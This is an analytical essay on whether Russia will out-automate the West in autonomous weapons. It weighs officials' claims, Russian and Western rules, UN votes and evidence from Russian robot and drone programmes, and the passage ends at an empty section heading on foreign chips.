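# The claim that Russia will out-automate the West because it has fewer ethical constraints

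## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

Since at least 2015, Western officials and defence writers have warned that Russia may field autonomous weapons before Western countries do, because ethical limits slow the West but not Russia. The warning usually includes China too, and sometimes authoritarian regimes in general. Most of those who have made it are American, and several held senior Pentagon posts at the time.

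An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. (UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.) People disagree about exactly which weapons fit this definition, and the disagreement matters in practice. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, points out that policy makers and commanders can use the same words to mean different machines.

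Suppose a small drone carries a camera and an explosive charge. If a soldier a few kilometres away watches the picture and flies the drone into a tank, that is remote control. Now suppose the drone also has software that can recognise a tank. If the software finds one and waits for the soldier to approve the strike, there is a human in the loop. If the soldier picks out the tank and the software only steers the drone through the last stretch of the attack, that is terminal guidance. Terminal guidance is useful against jamming, which blocks the radio or satellite signals a drone uses to communicate with its operator or find its position. The drone becomes an autonomous weapon when the soldier sends it towards a stretch of road and the software chooses which vehicle to attack.

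The technical difference between these arrangements can be small. *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) notes that torpedoes and other homing munitions have had some autonomy since the Second World War, and that nearly every modern military uses them. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. A version flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside, since only the software would differ. So it is hard to tell from a photograph of a Russian or American robot how much it decides for itself.

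Set out as an argument, the claim has three premises:

1. Russia is under fewer ethical limits than the West.
2. Russia can build and field autonomous weapons at scale.
3. Ethical limits decide who fields them first.

If all three premises hold, Russia will out-automate the West. Hardly anyone who makes the claim states all three. Proponents usually assert that Russia has fewer scruples, accept Russian announcements about its technical ability, and leave unstated the assumption that scruples determine who automates faster. The claim depends heavily on that assumption, because a country with no scruples can still fall behind if it lacks chips or engineers.

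### Work's hypothesis about distrust

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, gave an early and much-quoted version of the claim on 14 December 2015 at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His speech, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), was about the "third offset strategy". An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's strengths with better technology and new ways of organising forces, instead of matching the opponent's numbers. The United States had done this with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided munitions from the 1970s. Russia and China were catching up in guided munitions, and Work wanted the next advantage to come from artificial intelligence and from teams of humans and machines.

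Work quoted a prediction by Russia's chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, that fully robotic units might soon fight independently. He then hypothesized that authoritarian regimes regard people as "the weak link in the cog", think that they "cannot be trusted", and therefore "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His evidence was the Soviet "reconnaissance strike complex", a scheme for linking sensors to precision weapons, which the Soviets had meant to automate completely.

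The motive for automation here is distrust, not ethics. A ruler who fears that soldiers will blunder or disobey has a reason to prefer machines, whatever that ruler thinks of the morality of killing by software. Work did not think this preference would benefit authoritarian regimes. He said America's advantage was its people, and that "tech-savvy people who've grown up in a democracy" would "kick the crap out of" those who had grown up under an authoritarian regime. He would also welcome the competition pushing such regimes to give their soldiers more initiative, since that might make their armed forces more democratic over time. When a reporter asked whether the advantage would last, Work promised only "a marked advantage as we start".

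The Soviet scheme is weak evidence because it is a single case and was only a plan. Even if Work described the plan accurately, he inferred the motive from the design, and planners can also want full automation for speed. Work himself accepted that reason in some cases. He held that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but he made an exception for machines that defend against attacks too fast for people to handle, such as Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. He wanted his audience to support spending about $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget on war games, experiments and demonstrations, and he wanted Congress to sustain the effort from one administration to the next.

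Seven months after Work's speech, Horowitz considered whether autocracies have more reason than democracies to want such weapons. His article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), warned that a discussion confined to wealthy democracies might miss important trends. His 2018 article argues that nearly every type of regime has an incentive, though not the same one. He agrees with Work that handing some military decisions to algorithms appeals to autocracies because they do not trust their people. He later told IEEE Spectrum, in *AI's 6 Worst-Case Scenarios*, that autocrats have needed large numbers of soldiers to hold their populations down, and that some of those soldiers may change sides. But democracies want to spare their soldiers and lighten the burden of war on the public, and machines do both. Rich countries with small populations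 or high wages, such as Australia, Canada and much of Europe, have trouble recruiting and would gladly replace labour with capital.

If both sides want the weapons, other factors must decide who gets them first. Horowitz points to the cost of computing hardware, how much military AI can borrow from commercial AI, and whether armed forces will reorganise around it. His example of a failure is the American X-47B, a drone that could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it by itself. The US military did not fund it for production. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance in a service culture where pilots of crewed aircraft hold the high-status jobs, though an outsider could easily have mistaken the decision for moral restraint.

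### How distrust became a lack of ethics

Brecher, Niemi and Hill (2016) made the moral version of the argument in *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*, published on the website War on the Rocks on 10 August. They predicted that "battalions" of autonomous Russian machines would be on the battlefield in 2018, while Western governments would still be arguing over the wording of their own restrictions. Joseph Brecher was a retired US Army colonel, Heath Niemi a serving one, and Andrew Hill a professor at the US Army War College.

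Their main argument is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players, each guarding against the other, end up with a result that neither wanted. Each army can keep its robots under human control or make them fully autonomous. Neither likes full autonomy, because it carries some risk that people lose control of the machines. But an army that keeps humans in control decides more slowly and relies on communications that the enemy may disrupt, so it could lose decisively to an army with fully autonomous robots. Both armies fear this, so both choose full autonomy.

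The argument so far does not depend on one side being less moral than the other. Brecher and colleagues add that step, writing that America's adversaries follow "a different code of ethics or morality" and so worry less about the consequences. As support they quote Work's hypothesis, although it is about distrust of soldiers, not morality. They trim the quotation and leave out the sentences that follow, in which Work bets on the people of the democracies.

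The extra step also fits badly with the rest of their article. If the dilemma works as they describe, it drives scrupulous countries to full autonomy too, perhaps a little later, so ethical limits make little difference. Their own historical example suggests the same. The great powers of the 1930s signed treaties to restrain submarine warfare, but when war came, both Germany and the United States, a democracy, abandoned the restraint as soon as it suited them.

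Brecher and colleagues asked the US Defense Department to loosen Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, to allow the full development of lethal autonomous systems under some form of human judgment. They also urged Washington to refuse any binding treaty that would prohibit such weapons, and argued that an American arsenal was the most likely way to make rivals hold back.

By January 2018 the idea was common among American military leaders, who "like to highlight" that Russia lacks their own internal restrictions on lethal autonomy, according to Bendett (2018), *Russia Is Poised To Surprise The US In Battlefield Robotics*. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military, published the article in Defense One on 24 January 2018, and the American Foreign Policy Council, where he was a fellow, republished it. He contrasts Russia's drive to build armed ground robots with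 an American approach that officials called "slow and cautious". The article can be read as making the claim itself, but Bendett thought Russia's attitude to lethal autonomy was "more nuanced" than Westerners knew.

Bendett also explains the contrast mostly by factors other than ethics. He says Russia's defence minister had direct access to the president, a very small group made the final decisions, and the defence budget was steady. Russian planners expected to fight with tanks and armoured vehicles, so they wanted robots that resembled them. For the United States, he mentions ethical concerns about arming machines, but only after doubts about whether the vehicles would work and survive in battle. He wanted the Pentagon to consider larger fighting robots of its own and to spend more on AI, electronic warfare and defences against drones.

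### The Pentagon's AI centre and its interpreters

From 2020 the claim drew much of its authority from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces. At his first press conference, on 8 July 2020, the center's acting director, Nand Mulchandani, said that China and Russia were developing surveillance technology and combat systems with autonomy, and selling both abroad, "without providing any evidence of adequate technical or ethical safeguards". Kris Osborn, a journalist and former Pentagon official, quotes the sentence in The National Interest's *Can Chinese and Russian Drones Attack Without Human Approval?*, and The Washington Times (2020) reported its substance the same day.

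Taken literally, this is a complaint that two governments had not shown their safeguards. Mulchandani said that the United States was leading the world in the applications that mattered for national security, not that Russia would get ahead as a result of lacking safeguards. His immediate concern was with American technology companies. Google had left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, two years earlier, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains 'Overwhelming Support' From Tech Firms* (2020) describes him assuring the industry that it could work with a military that governed AI more strictly than its rivals did. Critics saw such comparisons as a sales pitch. VentureBeat's *NATO launches AI strategy and $1B fund as defense race heats up* cites a report in the online magazine OneZero that the Pentagon used rivals' reported progress to scare companies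 into military work.

Osborn supplied the steps that Mulchandani had left out. He wrote that people building weapons in Russia and China might face no ethical limits at all, and that both countries could therefore quickly make use of robots that find targets and fire by themselves. He presented this as a possibility and cited no Russian weapon as an example. He contrasted it with a Pentagon doctrine under which a human makes every decision to use lethal force. Breaking Defense, reporting on the same press conference, noted that the policy requires an elaborate review of such weapons but, contrary to common belief, does not ban them outright.

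A speech by Mark Esper, the defense secretary, on 9 September 2020 has also been linked to the claim. In The National Interest's *Would Russia Or China Unleash AI Weapons Without Human Control*, Osborn sets it beside a long-standing Pentagon worry that, in Osborn's words, Russia and China "will not operate within similar ethical guidelines". The speech itself, *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, makes a forecast about Russian capability. It lists the autonomous vehicles, aircraft and submarines that Moscow had announced and adds: "We expect them to deploy these capabilities in future combat zones." Esper did contrast American values with those of Moscow and Beijing, but his detailed charges concerned Chinese surveillance. He proposed common standards among allies, through a new AI Partnership for Defense. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown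 University, lists Britain, France, Israel, South Korea and Japan among those at the partnership's first meeting.

By April 2021, Work had left office and was speaking for a national commission on AI. He had also begun to describe the competition in terms of values. "This is as much a values competition as it is a technological competition," he said, according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He said authoritarian regimes would use technology in ways that reflected their principles of government. His examples again came from China and involved surveillance, and he asked for about $8 billion a year for AI research and development.

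Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the AI centre's new director, who stood beside him that day, made the case about Russia most directly. Osborn's *Is the Pentagon Prepared for Lethal Robotic Weapons Systems Unconstrained by Ethics?*, in The National Interest, reports that Groen raised the possibility that "an authoritarian regime, like Russia," could develop weaponised AI and that American forces might then be unable to respond in kind. The quotation probably dates from a briefing on 24 June 2021. A few weeks later Tadjdeh (2021) quoted him in National Defense magazine as saying that Russia's military "seeks to be a leader in weaponizing AI technology". He was drawing on a study his centre had commissioned, which counted more than 150 Russian military systems with AI at various stages of development.

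But Groen did not accept that ethics was a handicap. "We actually gain tempo and speed and capability", he said, by bringing ethical principles in from the beginning. Sixteen nations had joined the partnership to work out how to do this. Judging by his remarks in April, the gain comes through testing, because an ethical baseline shapes how the military tests and validates its systems, and the testing gives people grounds to trust them. Osborn adds that in an army exercise called Project Convergence, AI helped to complete the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it within seconds, with human decision-makers still in the loop.

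Groen had an institutional interest in saying this, since Defense Daily reported that his centre's duties included seeing that the armed services kept to ethical standards. He also gave no measurements. Still, his reply and the exercise weaken the half of the prisoner's dilemma about slow human decisions. The other half still holds, because a person can approve a strike in seconds only while the link to the weapon works, and good testing does not restore a link that an enemy has jammed.

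Later versions of the claim add little argument. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained after 2023 that the countries whose military AI "should worry us the most" were missing from an American-led declaration on responsible use. TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* lists Russia and China among the absentees, but also Brazil, India and Israel, so a missing signature is a poor sign of an authoritarian government. Senatus, in *Putin recently said that AI leaders are hesitant to impose restrictions*, an undated article to which Osborn contributed, asks whether Russia will deploy "terminator-type robots" and calls for ethical evaluation of such weapons. The evidence is Vladimir Putin's remark that leaders in AI hesitate to restrict it until concrete threats appear. Senatus treats this as Putin's own stance, though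 it can be read at least as easily as describing how those leaders behave.

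## What has Russia said about autonomous weapons, and are its rules looser than the West's?

Writers who say that Russia has fewer scruples about autonomous weapons often quote Gerasimov and President Putin. Neither man was talking about ethics.

Gerasimov's prediction of fully robotic units, which Work quoted in 2015, dates from early 2013. He made it in a speech to the Academy of Military Sciences, a body of Russian military scholars, and then published the text in a defence weekly. Most of the speech is about how wars had changed since the Arab Spring, and only a few lines concern robots. In those lines Gerasimov also predicted walking, crawling and flying machines on future battlefields, and he asked how Russia should fight an enemy that had such robots and which robots Russia itself needed. He posed these as research problems for his audience, and they covered defence as well as Russia's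 own weapons. He did not say who would build a fully robotic unit first or whether a person would approve its strikes.

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin told an audience of schoolchildren and students that the leader in AI will rule the world. He was speaking about AI in general, not weapons specifically, and said it brought huge opportunities and threats that are hard to foresee. He added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that Russia would share what it learned, as it does with nuclear technology. At the same event, he predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had lost would have to surrender, but he did not say that these drones would choose their own targets.

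Putin's 2025 orders matter more in practice. He told the armed forces to build AI into their command systems, and AI is also included in the State Armament Program, Russia's long-term plan for developing and buying weapons. The orders are good evidence that the leadership wants military AI, but weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because the AI in a command system may only sort reports and suggest options to an officer.

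### The debate inside the Russian military

The defence ministry's stated guideline is to keep a human in the loop. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) reports that ministry officials hold that AI should help commanders by gathering and processing information faster, and that a human commander should always make the final decision. A ministry document released in March 2023 provides for human control over many military uses of AI. It is probably the 2022 "Concept" for developing and using weapons with AI that Russia now cites abroad.

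Russian military writers disagree about the role humans will have in combat decisions. Some expect officers to end up mainly watching the battlefield, checking robotic systems' decisions and monitoring the orders to attack. Others think the military intends to hand combat decisions over to machines completely. In 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said robots would eventually replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively.

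The doubters in this debate mostly have practical objections. Some ministry researchers argue that a neural network learns only from the examples and manuals that experts give it, so it will miss the inventive and risky solutions that a good commander finds under pressure. They believe a lifetime of experience cannot be put into a program. An army that agrees has a reason to keep people in charge even if it has no moral qualms, a possibility that proponents of the claim rarely consider.

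Bendett reports that the ministry's officials think the leading countries, above all the United States, see AI as a way to dominate the world, and that Russia must therefore take a leading position itself. Brecher and colleagues had much the same fear about Russia.

None of this proves that Russian commanders follow the guideline. Bendett thought the public debate lagged behind a classified one and wondered whether a person could still make the right final decision as combat sped up. But the public record does not show that the Russian military has dismissed the question of human control.

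### Russia's position in Geneva

Russia has set out its official view most fully at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum in Geneva that discusses autonomous weapons. The forum decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, traces the Russian argument in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026).

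The argument starts from the premise that the commander who assigns a mission and orders it to go ahead is responsible under the laws of war for what the weapon does, and that a machine cannot take over this responsibility.

Russia holds that each state may decide for itself how its commanders control autonomous weapons. The methods it lists include building in fail-safes and limiting the kinds of target, the area, the time or the scale of an attack. It also lists testing the weapon in realistic conditions, training its operators, and keeping someone able to intervene or switch it off. A commander who has taken such steps need not approve every strike.

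Russia argues that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Armies must already distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive, and take precautions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Russia says it carries out these checks under its own procedures.

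Russia concludes from this that the world needs no new treaty. It also rejects the common standard of "meaningful human control" that many campaigners and governments want to write into law, calling it inappropriate and unrelated to existing law. In October 2025 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that moving the discussion out of the CCW would be "counterproductive".

The Russian position could allow the soldier to send a drone towards a stretch of road and let its software pick a vehicle, provided that a commander had set limits on the place, time and type of target and accepted responsibility for the result. Russia therefore insists on human responsibility but leaves room for autonomous weapons in the full sense. The weak point is verification, because if each state chooses its own form of control and reviews its own weapons, outsiders have no agreed test for whether it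 has failed.

Russia also told the UN in 2025 that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators. It argued that software does not get tired or frightened and can combine information from many sensors, so it may hit military targets more precisely and harm fewer civilians. The United States made a similar case in a 2018 paper to the CCW. The argument may be right for some weapons and wrong for others, and making it does not by itself show that a government has no ethical limits.

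Russia's draft AI law of March 2026 exempts defence, but the European Union's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Both leave military AI to other rules, so the Russian exemption alone doesn't show the lack of restraint that Western writers describe.

### What the American and British rules allow

The best-known Western rule is Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every lethal strike, contrary to Osborn's account of American doctrine.

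American officials have explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgment can vary with the weapon, the setting and the kind of fighting, and that judgment need not mean manual control. A person may exercise it by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then selects targets by itself, so the drone on the road could pass this test too.

The directive adds a procedural requirement that senior officials approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the weapons enter service. The officials consider whether a weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions, whether it can stay within the limits that commanders set, and whether its use would be lawful. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as those that defend ships and bases against sudden mass attacks while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review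 when the military need is urgent.

The American directive may slow the development of an autonomous weapon, but it does not forbid one. It is close to Russia's stated position in Geneva, which is that a human remains responsible, testing and limits provide control, and each government judges its own weapons. The main difference on paper is that the United States has published a detailed procedure, including which officials must sign and what they must check, while Russia has published principles but little about its procedures.

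On one point, Russia's treaty obligations are stricter than those of the United States. Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires it to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Britain's wording is stricter in tone. In 2022 its defence ministry ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase also leaves a good deal of room for interpretation, since someone must still decide what the context requires. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand want much more, and were among seven states that proposed negotiations on binding rules before the CCW's conference in November 2026. Russia's position is plainly looser than Austria's, but it is hard to find a difference between its written rules and those of the United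 States, whose weapons the claim's proponents mostly have in mind.

### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems every December since 2023. The resolutions are not binding, but they show where governments stand.

| Date of vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Countries voting no | United States | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
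| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | Yes | Yes |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Yes | Abstained |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | No | Yes or did not vote |

Russia is the only large military power that voted no all three times. When the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) was in committee, Russia objected that the draft was "one-sidedly and unjustifiably focused" on the risks of such weapons, according to the UN verbatim record. It wanted the work to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto.

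For two years the votes fitted the picture of a cautious West and an unwilling Russia fairly well, though there were already exceptions. Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained on the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), after voting yes a year earlier. The voting record doesn't include their reasons, but all six border Russia or Ukraine, and countries that fear a Russian attack may be reluctant to limit weapons they might need. If so, their position depended more on the threat they faced than on their kind of government.

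In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The resolution affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons. It also asks CCW members to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

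The United States and Russia also voted that day against a resolution to hold informal exchanges on military AI more broadly, which passed by 167 to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but it now objected that the resolution risked taking an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

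However, Russia's no votes may be a poor guide to its views on human control, because governments sometimes accept a principle but refuse to let the General Assembly impose it. Another resolution, passed the same day by 118 to 9, demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. Britain, France, Russia and the United States all voted against it, although the British, French and American governments had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

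Support for action recovered slightly in autumn 2026. In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which considers disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does, 156 states had backed the 2025 text, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In October 2026 the number was 163, according to the title of the coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

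In September, the CCW's 128 members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, a first step towards possible treaty talks according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia did not block the text, although it could have.

At the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thoni, explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

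Russia seems to have done more than the United States to weaken it. Reuters singled out Russian opposition, and the Associated Press (2026) reported that advocacy groups blamed obstruction "largely" on Russia. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency speaking personally, gave a more specific account in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). He said that Russia had insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions" and had blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the whole week's work took place informally.

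This difference in conduct is real and supports the first premise, but it concerns rules that do not yet exist. Russia and the United States were both as free to build autonomous weapons after the conference as before it.

### Where the gap is

Russia's written rules are a poor guide to its restraint because Russian forces have often broken them in Ukraine. According to the Lieber Institute article, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 there in 2025, a total 120 percent higher than in 2024. UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations describe Russian operators deliberately hunting civilians, a practice known as a "human safari".

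Some of the drones used in this way are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. The operator sees the target until the end and can call off the attack at any moment. This is good human control by the account Russia gave in Geneva, and operators have used it to kill civilians. The example supports the first premise because it shows Russian forces ignoring limits that their government accepts on paper. It is much weaker evidence that Russia will automate sooner. A force willing to attack civilians has one less reason to hold back an unreliable autonomous weapon, but these killings depended on a person choosing the victim.

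The US Congress has required the Pentagon to tell it within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and to report regularly on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Congress can also refuse to fund a programme it objects to. Russia's parliament has shown no comparable independence from the president on military matters.

Journalists and engineers also face greater risks in Russia than in the West. Since March 2022, Russian law has punished people for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases. A Russian reporter who found that an autonomous drone had killed civilians would have to weigh that risk before publishing. By contrast, Google employees openly protested against Project Maven before the company left it.

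Legal checks on military action vary within the West as well as between Russia and the West. Relatives of Iraqis killed during the British occupation of Basra took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2011. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the court cannot hear complaints about what Russian forces have done since. In the United States, judges have tended to dismiss lawsuits over drone strikes on the ground that such decisions belong to the president and Congress.

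These checks make it more likely that a Western government will have to answer for a weapon that kills the wrong people. It is less certain how much they delay new weapons. Congress can act before a weapon enters service, but newspaper investigations and lawsuits usually start after someone has died.

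## Why did Bendett and other analysts doubt that Russia could do it?

Fewer checks on its armed forces would help Russia automate only if it could build the weapons. In April 2021, Samuel Bendett doubted that it could do so soon. He studied Russian military robots at the Center for a New American Security and at CNA, a research organisation near Washington that works for the US military.

In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's Robot Army*, Bendett described the Russian and American programmes as much alike. Both militaries had grand plans for highly autonomous machines but still had machines that needed constant supervision, and both worried that AI might one day weaken human control. Russia faced these problems on a much tighter budget. He thought Russian leaders talked about human approval of strikes much as American leaders did, and his doubts were about engineering and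 money.

Russian developers wanted their machines to be more autonomous. Bendett knew of several projects for robots that would find their own way to a target and wait for a person to approve the strike. Two heavy drones, the Okhotnik and the Altius, would "supposedly" carry AI that could select, identify and destroy targets. But every Russian ground robot and drone then in use worked under constant human supervision, he said, and the talk of autonomy was "mostly rhetoric and future projections". The technology of the time did not allow anything truly autonomous.

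The Russian military was cautious even in jobs where a machine's speed matters most. In exercises in Crimea and on the Caspian Sea it had used AI to combine data from radars, aircraft and ships, and it wanted AI in the radars that warn of a nuclear attack. Bendett said people kept the final decision in these jobs too.

Bendett relied on public material, and a secret programme could have been further along. But Russian manufacturers had good reason to show off a robot that worked.

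### The Uran-9 in Syria

Bendett's main example was the Uran-9, a tracked robot the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon and a machine gun. Russian sources routinely described it as able to drive to a target a person had designated and destroy it on its own. But Bendett said that in all the public data on its tests, an operator was directing it by remote control.

Russia had already tried the robot in Syria. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Bendett (2018) explained in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* that the designers had meant the operator to work from up to 3 kilometres away. A team of the robots was supposed to extend that to 6 kilometres. Among low-rise buildings in Syria, the range was only 300 to 500 metres, so the operator had to stay close to the fighting. The manufacturer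 claimed to have hardened the data links against jamming, according to The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*. Operators still lost control 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.

The weapons and running gear did little better. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports that the cannon fired late six times and failed completely once. One of the optical systems often produced false signals, and the rollers and suspension springs were unreliable. The robot could fire only when it stood still, because its weapons and sights lacked stabilisation. Bendett thought a careful viewer might have guessed this from an earlier test video, in which the robot fired its machine gun on the move but stopped to fire its cannon.

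Anisimov concluded that robots of this kind could not yet do their job in conventional combat, and expected that to remain true for another 10 to 15 years. In the meantime he suggested using them once, against fixed and well-defended positions, with repair crews close by.

Of the failures, the lost connections count most against the claim. A robot with enough autonomy could have continued its mission, or at least driven back, when the signal failed. The developers therefore had a strong reason to make the Uran-9 more autonomous, and they were trying to. As far as outsiders can tell, a lack of working technology held them back, rather than ethical concerns.

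The programme continued after the trials. Military Periscope (2019) reported that in January 2019 the head of Kalashnikov, which makes the Uran-9, said the military had accepted the robot and the first production batch was nearly complete. Yet in October 2021 the commander of Russia's ground forces was still talking about accepting it into service in 2022 and holding large trials that year to decide how many to buy, according to Janes (2021). A Russian announcement that a robot has entered service is therefore weak evidence that it works or that soldiers have it in any number. The same caution applies to the count of Russian AI systems that Groen's centre had commissioned.

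### Money and people

Other analysts reached similar conclusions by looking at the Russian economy. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a signed commentary published by RAND, Burgess Laird predicted that Russia would not try to match American autonomous weapons. Oil revenue had fallen in the pandemic, and forecasters expected the economy to shrink by 5.5 percent that year. Laird thought Moscow would instead spend on nuclear arms and hypersonic missiles, where it had a record of success. Since the Cold War, Russia had seldom responded to an American advance by copying it.

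Laird's forecast was about competing with the United States under tight budgets. It was a reasonable guess about expensive systems, but it did not help predict what Russia would do in a long war in which small drones were cheap and many soldiers were dying.

Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, gave figures for the shortage of money. According to her *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to DARPA, had a budget of about €90 million in 2013. DARPA received about €3.57 billion in 2022, roughly forty times as much. The years differ, but the Russian budget had shrunk by 2018. In 2019 the Russian government estimated that its AI plan needed 56.8 billion roubles of state money over four years. In December 2022 it updated the plan and set aside about 24.6 billion over seven years, cutting the yearly amount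 by three-quarters.

Those plans covered AI in general, and Zysk could not tell whether the armed forces had suffered similar cuts, because Russia keeps most of the figures secret. The armed forces may well have avoided them, since the government planned to raise the share of its budget for the military and security services from 24 percent in 2022 to about 33 percent in 2023.

Russia had problems besides money. Zysk describes officials who choose projects for political reasons, widespread corruption and weak protection for inventors. Many computer specialists left after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and more followed when mobilisation began that September. Even German Gref, who runs the state-owned Sberbank and led much of Russia's AI planning, said that the departure of foreign companies would reduce competition and therefore innovation.

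Zysk largely accepted the claim's first premise, since she thought ethical limits were unlikely to have much effect on AI development under Russia's current regime. But she judged Russia "unlikely to become one of the global leaders" in AI, because having fewer ethical limits does not replace the engineers who have emigrated.

Bendett took a similar view in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024). He expected Russia to lag behind the United States and China in the near to medium term. Sanctions had cut it off from established suppliers. The government was trying to develop at home what it could no longer buy abroad, and would also rely on China. Bendett found it hard to establish whether the Russian military had used any AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine.

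Both analysts thought that a weakened Russia could still be dangerous. Zysk noted that heavy losses in Ukraine gave Moscow more reason to pursue AI, to make up for missing soldiers and equipment. Bendett warned that the further Russia saw itself falling behind, the more risk it might accept with AI. On this view, Russia might be the first to field an unreliable autonomous weapon because it was losing the technological competition, whereas proponents of the claim expect it to pull ahead.

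### Kronshtadt's swarm

By April 2026, analysts could check such forecasts against four years of full-scale war. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) draws on Russian policy documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Kateryna Bondar is a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

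One of Bondar's cases is Kronshtadt, a private company that makes large long-range drones and depends on state contracts. In 2021 it presented a combat drone called the Grom, which would command up to ten smaller drones, some to scout and others to attack. The smaller drones would exchange data, take over one another's tasks in flight and pass the leadership between them, so they would need little contact with the aircraft that launched them. In the company's general description of its swarms, a person still planned the mission and designated the targets.

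In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that it would develop swarm software with another drone maker, which Bondar takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own efforts had failed. At an arms show the next year it displayed a Grom with a new airframe but gave no evidence that the drone was ready for service. Bondar found no proof that anyone had used such a swarm in combat, and the Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm that anyone had. Russia has been willing to send half-finished weapons to the front, so somebody would probably have seen the swarm if it had existed.

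Kronshtadt's Orion drone was also less advanced than its publicity suggested. Ukrainian specialists who took apart downed Orions found many commercial American parts, but not the computers that a drone typically needs to run AI on board. By August 2025, industry observers said the company was heading for bankruptcy. It had lost a strategic investor, its debts were mounting and subcontractors were suing it.

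### Foreign chips and foreign models

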